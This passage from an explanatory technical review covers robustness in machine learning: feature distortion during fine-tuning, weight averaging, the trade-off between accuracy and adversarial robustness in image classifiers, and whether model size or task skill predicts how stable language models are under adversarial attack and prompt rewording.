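Training only the head raises *v* to 1, which makes the network right for every input. Full fine-tuning raises *v* and *b*₁ together until their product reaches 1, here at *v* = 0.79 and *b*₁ = 1.27. It never changes *b*₂, because *x*₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data, so *b*₂ has no effect on the training error. The network then outputs *x*₁ + 0.79*x*₂, which is exactly right on that data, but the *x*₂ term is 21% too small.

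In the same way, fine-tuning on daylight pictures of deer could change the features that matter in daylight and fit the head to them. The features for night pictures would then not match the new head. The two-stage method avoids this in the example because *v* is already 1 when the second stage begins and there is no error left to correct.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the new data vary in directions that the training data do not cover, full fine-tuning has a much larger out-of-distribution error throughout training than training only the head.

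Kumar and colleagues also checked the explanation on real networks by testing whether full fine-tuning did badly only because it went on too long. They chose the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best OOD accuracy, which a developer normally cannot know, but full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone.

In a task with 17 kinds of animals, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for in-distribution pictures and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution pictures. The theory predicts a difference of this kind, but this one is small, whereas in the linear example the features do not move at all along the direction the training data doesn't cover. The two-stage method moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far, which is better support for the theory.

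Full fine-tuning does better than training only the head when the shift is small. On CIFAR-10.1, a close re-creation of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for training only the head. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because those features need to change.

Language models may avoid some of the distortion. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* points out that the studies finding strong OOD generalisation after fine-tuning phrased the task as text for the model to complete. This requires no new head, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

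The two-stage method can also make a model react more strongly to altered images. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a driving model after fine-tuning on only 1,000 video frames. Its output reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened frames as before, and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. The two-stage method increased these reactions by further factors of 1.96 and 1.60. A strong reaction is not necessarily an error, and a weak one could mean that the model is ignoring the camera, according to the study. Still, the method's success with image classifiers evidently does not carry over to every model and small dataset.

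### How effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the data during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10, and networks pretrained on Google's JFT collection to classify ImageNet. Effective robustness generally rose, peaked and then faded. Networks that started from random weights never had much.

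In these experiments, ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising while effective robustness faded. On their line, an ordinary model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 gets 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 95% gets 87.8%. Suppose a network scores 90% and 82% halfway through fine-tuning, and 95% and 87.8% at the end. Its effective robustness has dropped from 2.5 points to zero, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 has risen by 5.8 points.

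Effective robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in networks pretrained on larger and more varied data. On ImageNetV2 the advantage was gone by the end of fine-tuning, but some effective robustness remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

The network may lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because it forgets what it learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but its effective robustness was no higher. None of the other remedies they tried kept effective robustness high at high accuracy either.

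### Averaging the weights before and after

A simple method found soon afterwards does keep some of it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

*θ* = (1 − *α*) · *θ*₀ + *α* · *θ*₁

Here *θ*₀ are the original weights, *θ*₁ are the fine-tuned weights, and *α* is a number from 0 to 1. They recommend *α* = 0.5 when a developer has no better information. The result is a single network, so it is no slower to run than the original.

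The table shows results for a large CLIP model. The values of *ρ*, the effective robustness on ImageNetV2, come from applying the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues to the published accuracies.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | *ρ* on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Head only | 85.2% | 75.8% | +0.3 | 76.1% | 72.6% |
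| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Averaged weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning removed all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, although it raised accuracy there by 6.3 points. On ImageNet-A, it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. Averaging restored only about a third of the lost effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but the averaged model was more accurate than the other three on ImageNet and on the shifted tests as a whole.

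Wortsman and colleagues found that when they averaged a model's original and fine-tuned weights, accuracy stayed high all the way along the straight line between them. This is surprising because averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights usually gives one that does no better than chance, though fine-tuning differs in that it starts from the original weights.

When only the head changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which makes the benefit easier to explain. The two models make different mistakes. The original model tends to be more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet pictures, so the more suitable model usually has more influence on the average. Why averaging also works when all the layers change is an open question.

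Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. In one comparison, two learning rates gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift, a difference that a developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would have missed.

Recent studies have applied the method to newer models:

- *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on bird species. Averaging raised its score on a held-out bird dataset from 71.6 to 82.3, and its score on the target dataset from 91.1 to 91.5. On a second, harder measure, the held-out score rose only from 13.7 to 15.1. The test covered one model and one training run.
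- *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) found that averaging made robot-control models better at a new task under changed conditions, while they kept more of their general abilities.
- *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used averaging after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The averaged models kept the varied answers of an early stage of training and the accuracy of a late one. That is a useful result, but variety of answers is not a measure of robustness to shift.

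### Question answering shows a similar pattern

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID data were SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The OOD data were 15 other sets of questions about news, product reviews, film plots, medical articles and other texts.

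Fully fine-tuned models all fell along the same line when out-of-distribution scores were plotted against in-distribution scores, whatever their architecture. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, effective robustness did not correlate strongly with model size. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters made no noticeable difference, and neither did two methods designed to improve robustness.

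Models not fine-tuned on SQuAD were well above the line. Some answered with no examples, and others used in-context learning, where the prompt includes a few solved examples and the weights stay the same. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on SQuAD, effective robustness fell as they increased the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024.

The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model and about the same on the other datasets, so fine-tuning did not necessarily make the models worse on other texts. A user with questions about both Wikipedia and other texts would do better with the fine-tuned model.

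The advantage of in-context learning may also depend on what the model saw in pretraining. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages, whose text could not have been in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning did better on the training language. On five other, increasingly distant languages, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the nearest.

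A model's size can matter more after fine-tuning than an in-distribution (ID) test suggests. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. All 14 fine-tuned models had a smaller prediction error on familiar experiments than the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did on new experiments.

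Before fine-tuning, larger models did better than smaller ones on both familiar and new experiments. Afterwards, in the two model families compared, their lead had shrunk to 0.014 and 0.026 on familiar experiments but was still 0.104 and 0.172 on new ones. Two models with almost the same ID score could therefore differ clearly on new data, and the larger one was usually better. This is an exception to the rule that size adds nothing once ID performance is equal, though the familiar experiments may have become too easy to reveal differences between the models.

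Fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model, because the developer can choose what it rewards. When Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned pathology models to ignore staining and scanning differences, the agreement between Phikon-v2's feature clusters and the presence of a tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also found better robustness in every model it tested, and mostly equal or better performance on medical tasks. However, several models' confidence became a less reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

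### Why an adversary can make accuracy costly

The trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy has a different cause. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple case in which no classifier can score high on both, however much data it learns from.

Suppose the label *y* is +1 for a deer and −1 for a raccoon, with equal probability. One reliable feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* weak features follows a bell curve with average *ηy* and standard deviation 1.

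If *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If ordinary accuracy is the only goal, a classifier should use the weak features.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2*η*, can make a deer's weak features look exactly like a raccoon's by lowering the average of each from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses only the average of the weak features is then right 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

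Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. In unaltered data, they agree on the label in a share *p* of cases and conflict in the other 1 − *p*. Let *a* be a classifier's error rate when they agree and *c* its error rate when they conflict. Its ordinary error *δ* is then

*δ* = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *c*

The attack reverses the weak features. An animal whose reliable feature is right now looks exactly like an unaltered conflict with the opposite label, so the classifier is right on it only as often as it was wrong on such conflicts, which is *c*. An animal whose reliable feature is wrong now looks like an unaltered case of agreement with the opposite label, and the classifier is right at rate *a*. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

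*p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *a* ≤ *δ* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

where the inequality holds because *p* is at least one half. When *p* is 95%, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

To exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered data, a classifier has to rely on the weak features when they conflict with the reliable one. Such conflicts occur in only 5% of unaltered cases, but the attack raises that to 95%.

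Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained adversarially in this setting does not use the weak features. Its ordinary and robust accuracy are then both 95%. With ordinary training, the same classifier has more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy.

### Two parts of robust error

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong, or because it was right but the adversary could push the input across the boundary between two answers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

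robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the answer. Applying this split to the accuracies that Tsipras and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, with colour changes of up to 8/255, gives the following:

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
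|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 7.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Half ordinary, half perturbed | 15.3% | 47.2% | 62.4% |
| Perturbed pictures only | 20.4% | 37.6% | 58.1% |

Adversarial training more than halved the boundary error but added 12.6 points of natural error. The increase in natural error depends on the size of the perturbation. It was only 2.6 points with a limit of 2/255, and there was no increase on MNIST with a small perturbation.

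Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs on a line, where the label alternates between intervals as wide as the largest permitted perturbation. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but an adversary can always move an input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

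Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose the balance. For labels of +1 and −1, it looks for a scoring function *f* that minimises the average of

*φ*(*f*(*x*) · *y*) + max over *x′* of *φ*(*f*(*x*) · *f*(*x′*)/*λ*)

where *x′* is a perturbed copy of *x*, and *φ* is a loss that shrinks as the number in brackets grows. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second rewards giving *x* and *x′* scores with the same sign, whether or not the answer is correct, so it pushes the boundary away from the data. A smaller *λ* puts more weight on robustness.

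### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Real pictures may not resemble these constructed cases. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if pictures of different classes are far enough apart. Suppose every possible deer picture is at least 2*r* from every possible raccoon picture, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest such picture. A deer picture moved by less than *r* is still closer to the original than to any raccoon picture, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

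They measured the distance between pictures in four datasets as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual limit on perturbations is 0.031. The classes were also more than far enough apart in the other three datasets, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures. By contrast, the classes touch in the stripes of Zhang and colleagues and overlap in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

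These measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because a sample can be well separated even if the underlying classes overlap. Consider a sample of 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' model with 10,000 weak features. Any two examples from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the adversary needs to change each feature by only 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test even though the trade-off in that model is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the whole distribution.

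In their training experiments, an adversarially trained network got about 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures right, but only 43.5% of attacked test pictures. So the network could fit the training data robustly, but that robustness generalised poorly to new pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

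If poor generalisation is the problem, methods that improve it should raise both ordinary and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised the ordinary accuracy of one network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly lowered robust accuracy for two other training methods.

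More data has helped much more. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 79.6% ordinary accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on hundreds of millions of generated images, and it reached 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, the latter against a stronger attack with the same limit on perturbations. Their network was also much larger, so data alone may not explain the gain. But because it did better on both measures, a conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy built into CIFAR-10 cannot have caused most of the earlier network's loss of ordinary accuracy.

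An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues seems to contradict this. They found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training pictures were scarce, and reduced it when they used the whole dataset. But their largest training sets were tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of pictures in the later work, so the loss of accuracy may grow at first and then shrink as the training set gets larger.

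Theory also suggests the structure of the data matters. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study data in which a few hidden factors determine many visible numbers. They cite estimates that CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 numbers each, vary in only about 35 independent ways. For two types of data, they prove that the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy also comes close to the best possible robust accuracy if the hidden factors affect the visible numbers strongly enough. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues lack this structure because the noise in each is independent.

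*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes another explanation, from Nakkiran, that a network may lose accuracy because it is too simple to be both accurate and robust. If so, extra parameters could help, which is consistent with the law of robustness. The paper also cites a proof that adversarial training leads to a classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy as the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero.

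The evidence suggests that most of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen on standard image datasets comes from limited data, network size and training methods. Some of it could be unavoidable, particularly for large perturbations, and no method has yet eliminated it on CIFAR-10.

The two trade-offs can also occur together. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested vision-language models on flowers, food and cars after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. As the researchers put more of the fine-tuned middle and deep layers into the original model, both ordinary and robust accuracy fell on these datasets. The deep layers had apparently become specialised to ImageNet's objects, so the paper recommends changing only the early layers.

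### When specialising is the right choice

How much a developer should specialise a model depends on how often it will process each kind of data. Compared with unmodified CLIP, full fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 on the shifted tests. If all mistakes matter equally, full fine-tuning is better than unmodified CLIP when more than a third of the pictures in use resemble ImageNet. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning beats training only the head when at least about 76% of the pictures resemble the fine-tuning data. On average, the two-stage method and weight averaging do better than full fine-tuning on both kinds of data, so they are worth trying first.

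The same reasoning applies to adversarial attacks. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.6 points on unaltered pictures and raises it by 41.9 points on attacked ones, so it raises overall accuracy if attacks make up more than about 23% of the inputs. It can still be worthwhile at a lower share if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. It would be a poor choice for biologists whose camera-trap pictures nobody has a reason to alter.

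Specialising also makes sense when the general model is weak. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned language models for decision tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions. A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 22.2% to 60.5% on that task, while a more capable model with 4 billion parameters gained much less overall. The gains were limited to the kinds of task in the training data.

Camera traps are another such case. Without fine-tuning, CLIP scored below 30% on iWildCam pictures from new cameras, so it had little general ability there to preserve. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on pictures from familiar cameras, then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this raised performance on the new cameras by 6.2 points and lowered it on the familiar ones by at most 0.3 points.

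## Language models: whether size or skill predicts stability

Size made little difference to how well fully fine-tuned question-answering models handled new kinds of text. It may still matter when an adversary alters the input or a user rewords a question, but larger models may do better in those cases only because they are more skilled.

### Larger models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models they used had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Pythia is a set of open models with the same design and training data, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size.

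They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples. The six tasks were to detect spam, tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. They used only the first four for Qwen2.5.

As in the study of image models by Zimmerli and colleagues, the attack success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 emails right and another gets 60, and an attack then changes the answer on a tenth of the correct ones. The first model is left with 81 correct answers and the second with 54, but the attack success rate is 10% for both. Comparing accuracy after the attack would make the second model look far less robust, because it would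 count errors the model was already making. The attack success rate therefore separates fragility from lack of skill, although greater confidence may still protect the more accurate model.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

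Accuracy on unaltered text may explain part of the contrast. The smallest Pythia model classified about 86% of film reviews correctly and the largest about 96%, so accuracy increased with size along with robustness. On spam, even the smallest model was 98% accurate, so larger models had little room to improve. But the word-length task doesn't fit this explanation, because accuracy rose from 88% to 96% without any gain in robustness.

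Size helped more consistently in a seventh test, which measured whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 kept refusing harmful requests under attack. Larger versions were steadily more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to their developers' safety training, since larger models learn more from each example of it.

### Fewer examples but more computation

They tested that idea with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

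Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because the computation for each example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a small model needs ten rounds and a model ten times its size needs five, the larger one uses about five times as much computation. The two would use about the same amount only if the larger model needed a single round.

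It is less clear why larger models need fewer examples. Part of the reason may be that they often start out more robust, so they need less improvement to reach the same level. Howe and colleagues found that such models kept their initial advantage during adversarial training but did not increase it. Larger models may also have learned more useful features in pretraining, which would let them learn what to ignore from fewer examples.

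Larger models also kept more of their robustness when the attack in the test differed slightly from the one in training. When the difference was bigger, no model did well, whatever its size.

In the spam experiment, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. This was true for every model size, but the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less computation than attack, though only for models larger than any they trained.

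### Three sizes of reward model

Reward models score the answers of another language model, usually to guide that model's training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. Its developers had trained it on 26 million judgements about which of two answers is better. An attack succeeded if it altered a poor answer so that the model scored it above a good one.

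| Parameters | First kind of attack | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86% | 86% | 95% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 68% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 84% | 88% | 94% |

The middle-sized model was the most robust, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest. In a fourth test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into good answers. This raised the score in 0.5% of cases for the smallest model, 0.6% for the middle one and 2.0% for the largest.

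With 300 poor answers to attack, the gap in the first two columns between the middle model and the other two is too large to be sampling error. But there was only one model of each size, so the result could reflect a quirk of one training run. The largest model also started from a different generation of Llama, Meta's family of open models.

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 report on a public competition, the organisers also found only a limited correlation between the robustness of complete agent systems and their size or capability.

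### Skill and consistent answers

Without an adversary, skill looks like a much better predictor of stability than size. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on film reviews to 45% on graduate-level science questions.

Each model answered every question under 24 settings. These combined two prompt wordings, two or four solved examples, three levels of stray characters, and two values of temperature, which controls how random the output is. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

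Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in output consistency. The fitted line had a slope of 1.05, so each extra point of accuracy came with about one extra point of consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust on a task by mastering it, and that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

They also compared the results with a chance baseline. If a model has accuracy *a* and each answer is right or wrong independently, the probability that all 24 answers are right is *a*²⁴, which is about 0.38 for an accuracy of 96% and about 0.005 for 80%. On film reviews, the models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the questions, far above the baseline.

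The baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose one model always gets the same 80 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 20. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 100%. A second model has an 80% chance of getting each question right every time it answers, so its consistency is about 0.5%. Any real model will fall between the two, since some questions are easier than others. Beating the baseline therefore shows mainly that a model's errors tend to fall on the same questions.

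### How much of the link is built in

Some connection between accuracy and consistency is a matter of arithmetic. If a model gives different answers to a question, at least one of the 24 must be wrong. The share of inconsistent questions can therefore be at most 24 times the error rate:

consistency ≥ 1 − 24 · (1 − *a*)

| Accuracy | Chance baseline | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 76% |
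| 96% | 38% | 4% |
| 92% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0% |

A model with nearly perfect accuracy has to be consistent. Below about 96% accuracy, however, any consistency from 0% to 100% is mathematically possible, so this constraint alone cannot explain the correlation that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found.

However, the two measures also share a cause, because both count the questions that a model reliably knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest anew each time. Its accuracy is 62.5% and its consistency about 50%. If it learns enough to know 90% of the answers, these figures rise to 92.5% and about 90%. This fits the idea that robustness comes with skill, but it doesn't show whether one model is steadier than another on the questions that neither knows well.

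The figure of 92.4% also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. In the published results, about 87% of the variation in accuracy is between datasets and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The correlation therefore mostly shows that models answer easy datasets more consistently than hard ones. It is much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models will be more consistent on the same task, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

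Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite ToRR, an independent benchmark of questions about tables that scores robustness separately from performance. On its WikiTableQuestions dataset, where most models do well, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 across the published scores of 14 models. On FinQA, a harder dataset of financial questions, it is −0.11. The FinQA correlation is this low because of one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which got only 4% of the questions right but had the highest robustness score. ToRR counts a model as robust if its score on a question stays the same, so a model that always fails counts as robust. Without the Llama model, the correlation is 0.61.

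A model can also look stable because it refuses to answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. One of the datasets, SimpleQA, contains questions about obscure facts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got only 0.9% of the original questions right, yet its result changed between wordings on just 4%, because it nearly always declined to answer. GPT-4.1 was more useful but much less stable. It got 38% right, and its result changed on 30%.

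### Similar skill, similar stability

The results of Faghih and colleagues support the link between skill and stability on tasks that models can mostly do. The table shows eight of their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The last column is the share of problems on which a model's result changed between wordings.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on original wording | Result changed |
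|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 78% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 83% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 91% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 91% | 22% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 95% | 17% |

Larger Qwen3 models were more stable, but size seems to improve stability only by improving accuracy. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was about as accurate and stable as the two Llama models with 8 billion. The two largest Qwen3 models also had nearly the same accuracy and stability, although one is more than twice the size of the other.

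Even the most accurate models in the table changed their result on about one problem in six. Average accuracy does not show these changes, because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the smallest Llama 3 model had exactly the same accuracy on the original wording as when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across wordings, but the two results differed on 17% of the questions.

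Accuracy and consistency also improved together, with no change in model size, when the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering.

### Similar skill, different stability

The pattern has clear exceptions, including one in the study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, differed by only one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The larger model gave consistent answers on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The fitted line predicts a gap of about one point, and with 100 questions, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

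On MMLU, a broad exam, the larger model led by 6 points in accuracy and by a reported 40% in consistency. The extra size may have helped, but a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of differences in training. Someone who looked only at their accuracy on BoolQ would have missed a large difference in reliability.

Models of the same size can also differ in stability. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but other splits are possible. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models with these other splits on six tasks in up to 27 languages.

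With the usual splits, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.9 and 64.7. With random splits, Llama lost 23.8% of its score and Qwen3 lost only 11.4%. Their starting scores differed more on some individual tasks, but Llama also lost more where the two started close together. On a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, Llama started at 64.5 and lost 25.8%, while Qwen3 started at 65.2 and lost 12.2%.

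Users would rarely change how text is split into tokens, but a developer can do so by modifying the tokenizer after training. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning models on text with varied splits made them less sensitive to such changes. This stability therefore depends partly on how the training text is split, and accuracy on normally split text does not measure it.

### Whether larger models are steadier under rewording

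The most direct test of parameter count found no reliable relationship between model size and stability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models with 1.0 billion to 7.6 billion parameters on five datasets, using four main versions of the prompt. They measured the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy.

The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.244 to 0.474 across the five datasets. It was positive in four of them, meaning that larger models tended to be less stable, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual level, so the audit could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

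The spread varied widely between models. On a dataset of short film reviews, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8 points, while Mistral-7B had a spread of 50. Three model families appeared in two sizes each, which gives 15 comparisons across the five datasets. The larger model had a wider spread in ten, a narrower spread in three and the same spread in two.

Some of this instability may come from the scoring. In a separate test, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five of the models to reason before answering, but a program still scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 80% to 14%. When they scored the final answers from the same replies instead, they recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

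They left that prompt out of the spread, but a similar problem may remain. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 92 points on the film reviews, so its worst accuracy was at most 8%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so the model was probably replying in a form that the scoring program couldn't read rather than misjudging nearly every review.

Other studies have found differences in both directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that the largest Llama 2 chat model performed better on average than the smallest but varied slightly more between prompts. The largest model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) gives results for models that answer questions about pictures. The table lists these alongside the Qwen3 results on GSM8K.

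| Models | What varied | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7 and 70 billion parameters | Performance between prompts (standard deviation) | 0.133 | 0.156 |
| Gemma 3, a smaller version and 27 billion | Accuracy between prompt formats | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 32 billion | Accuracy between prompt formats | 7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3, 0.6 and 32 billion | Share of problems with a changed result | 48% | 16% |

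The broadest evidence in favour of size comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who studied 50 open models. They looked inside the decision as well as at the final answer, by calculating how much each combination of words in a question contributes to the model's score for the right answer. They then changed small details of the prompt, such as capital letters, and calculated the contributions again. If a contribution changes from *I* to *I′*, its instability is

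2 · |*I* − *I′*| / (|*I*| + |*I′*|)

The instability score is 0 if a contribution doesn't change, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if it changes sign. The models' average scores over the important word combinations ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Within each series, larger models had lower scores. But even the steadiest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 1.27, which is equivalent to a contribution growing about 4.5-fold. In many cases the contributions changed greatly while the answer stayed the same.

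Qin and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were less stable than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. A large total parameter count can therefore be a misleading sign of stability.

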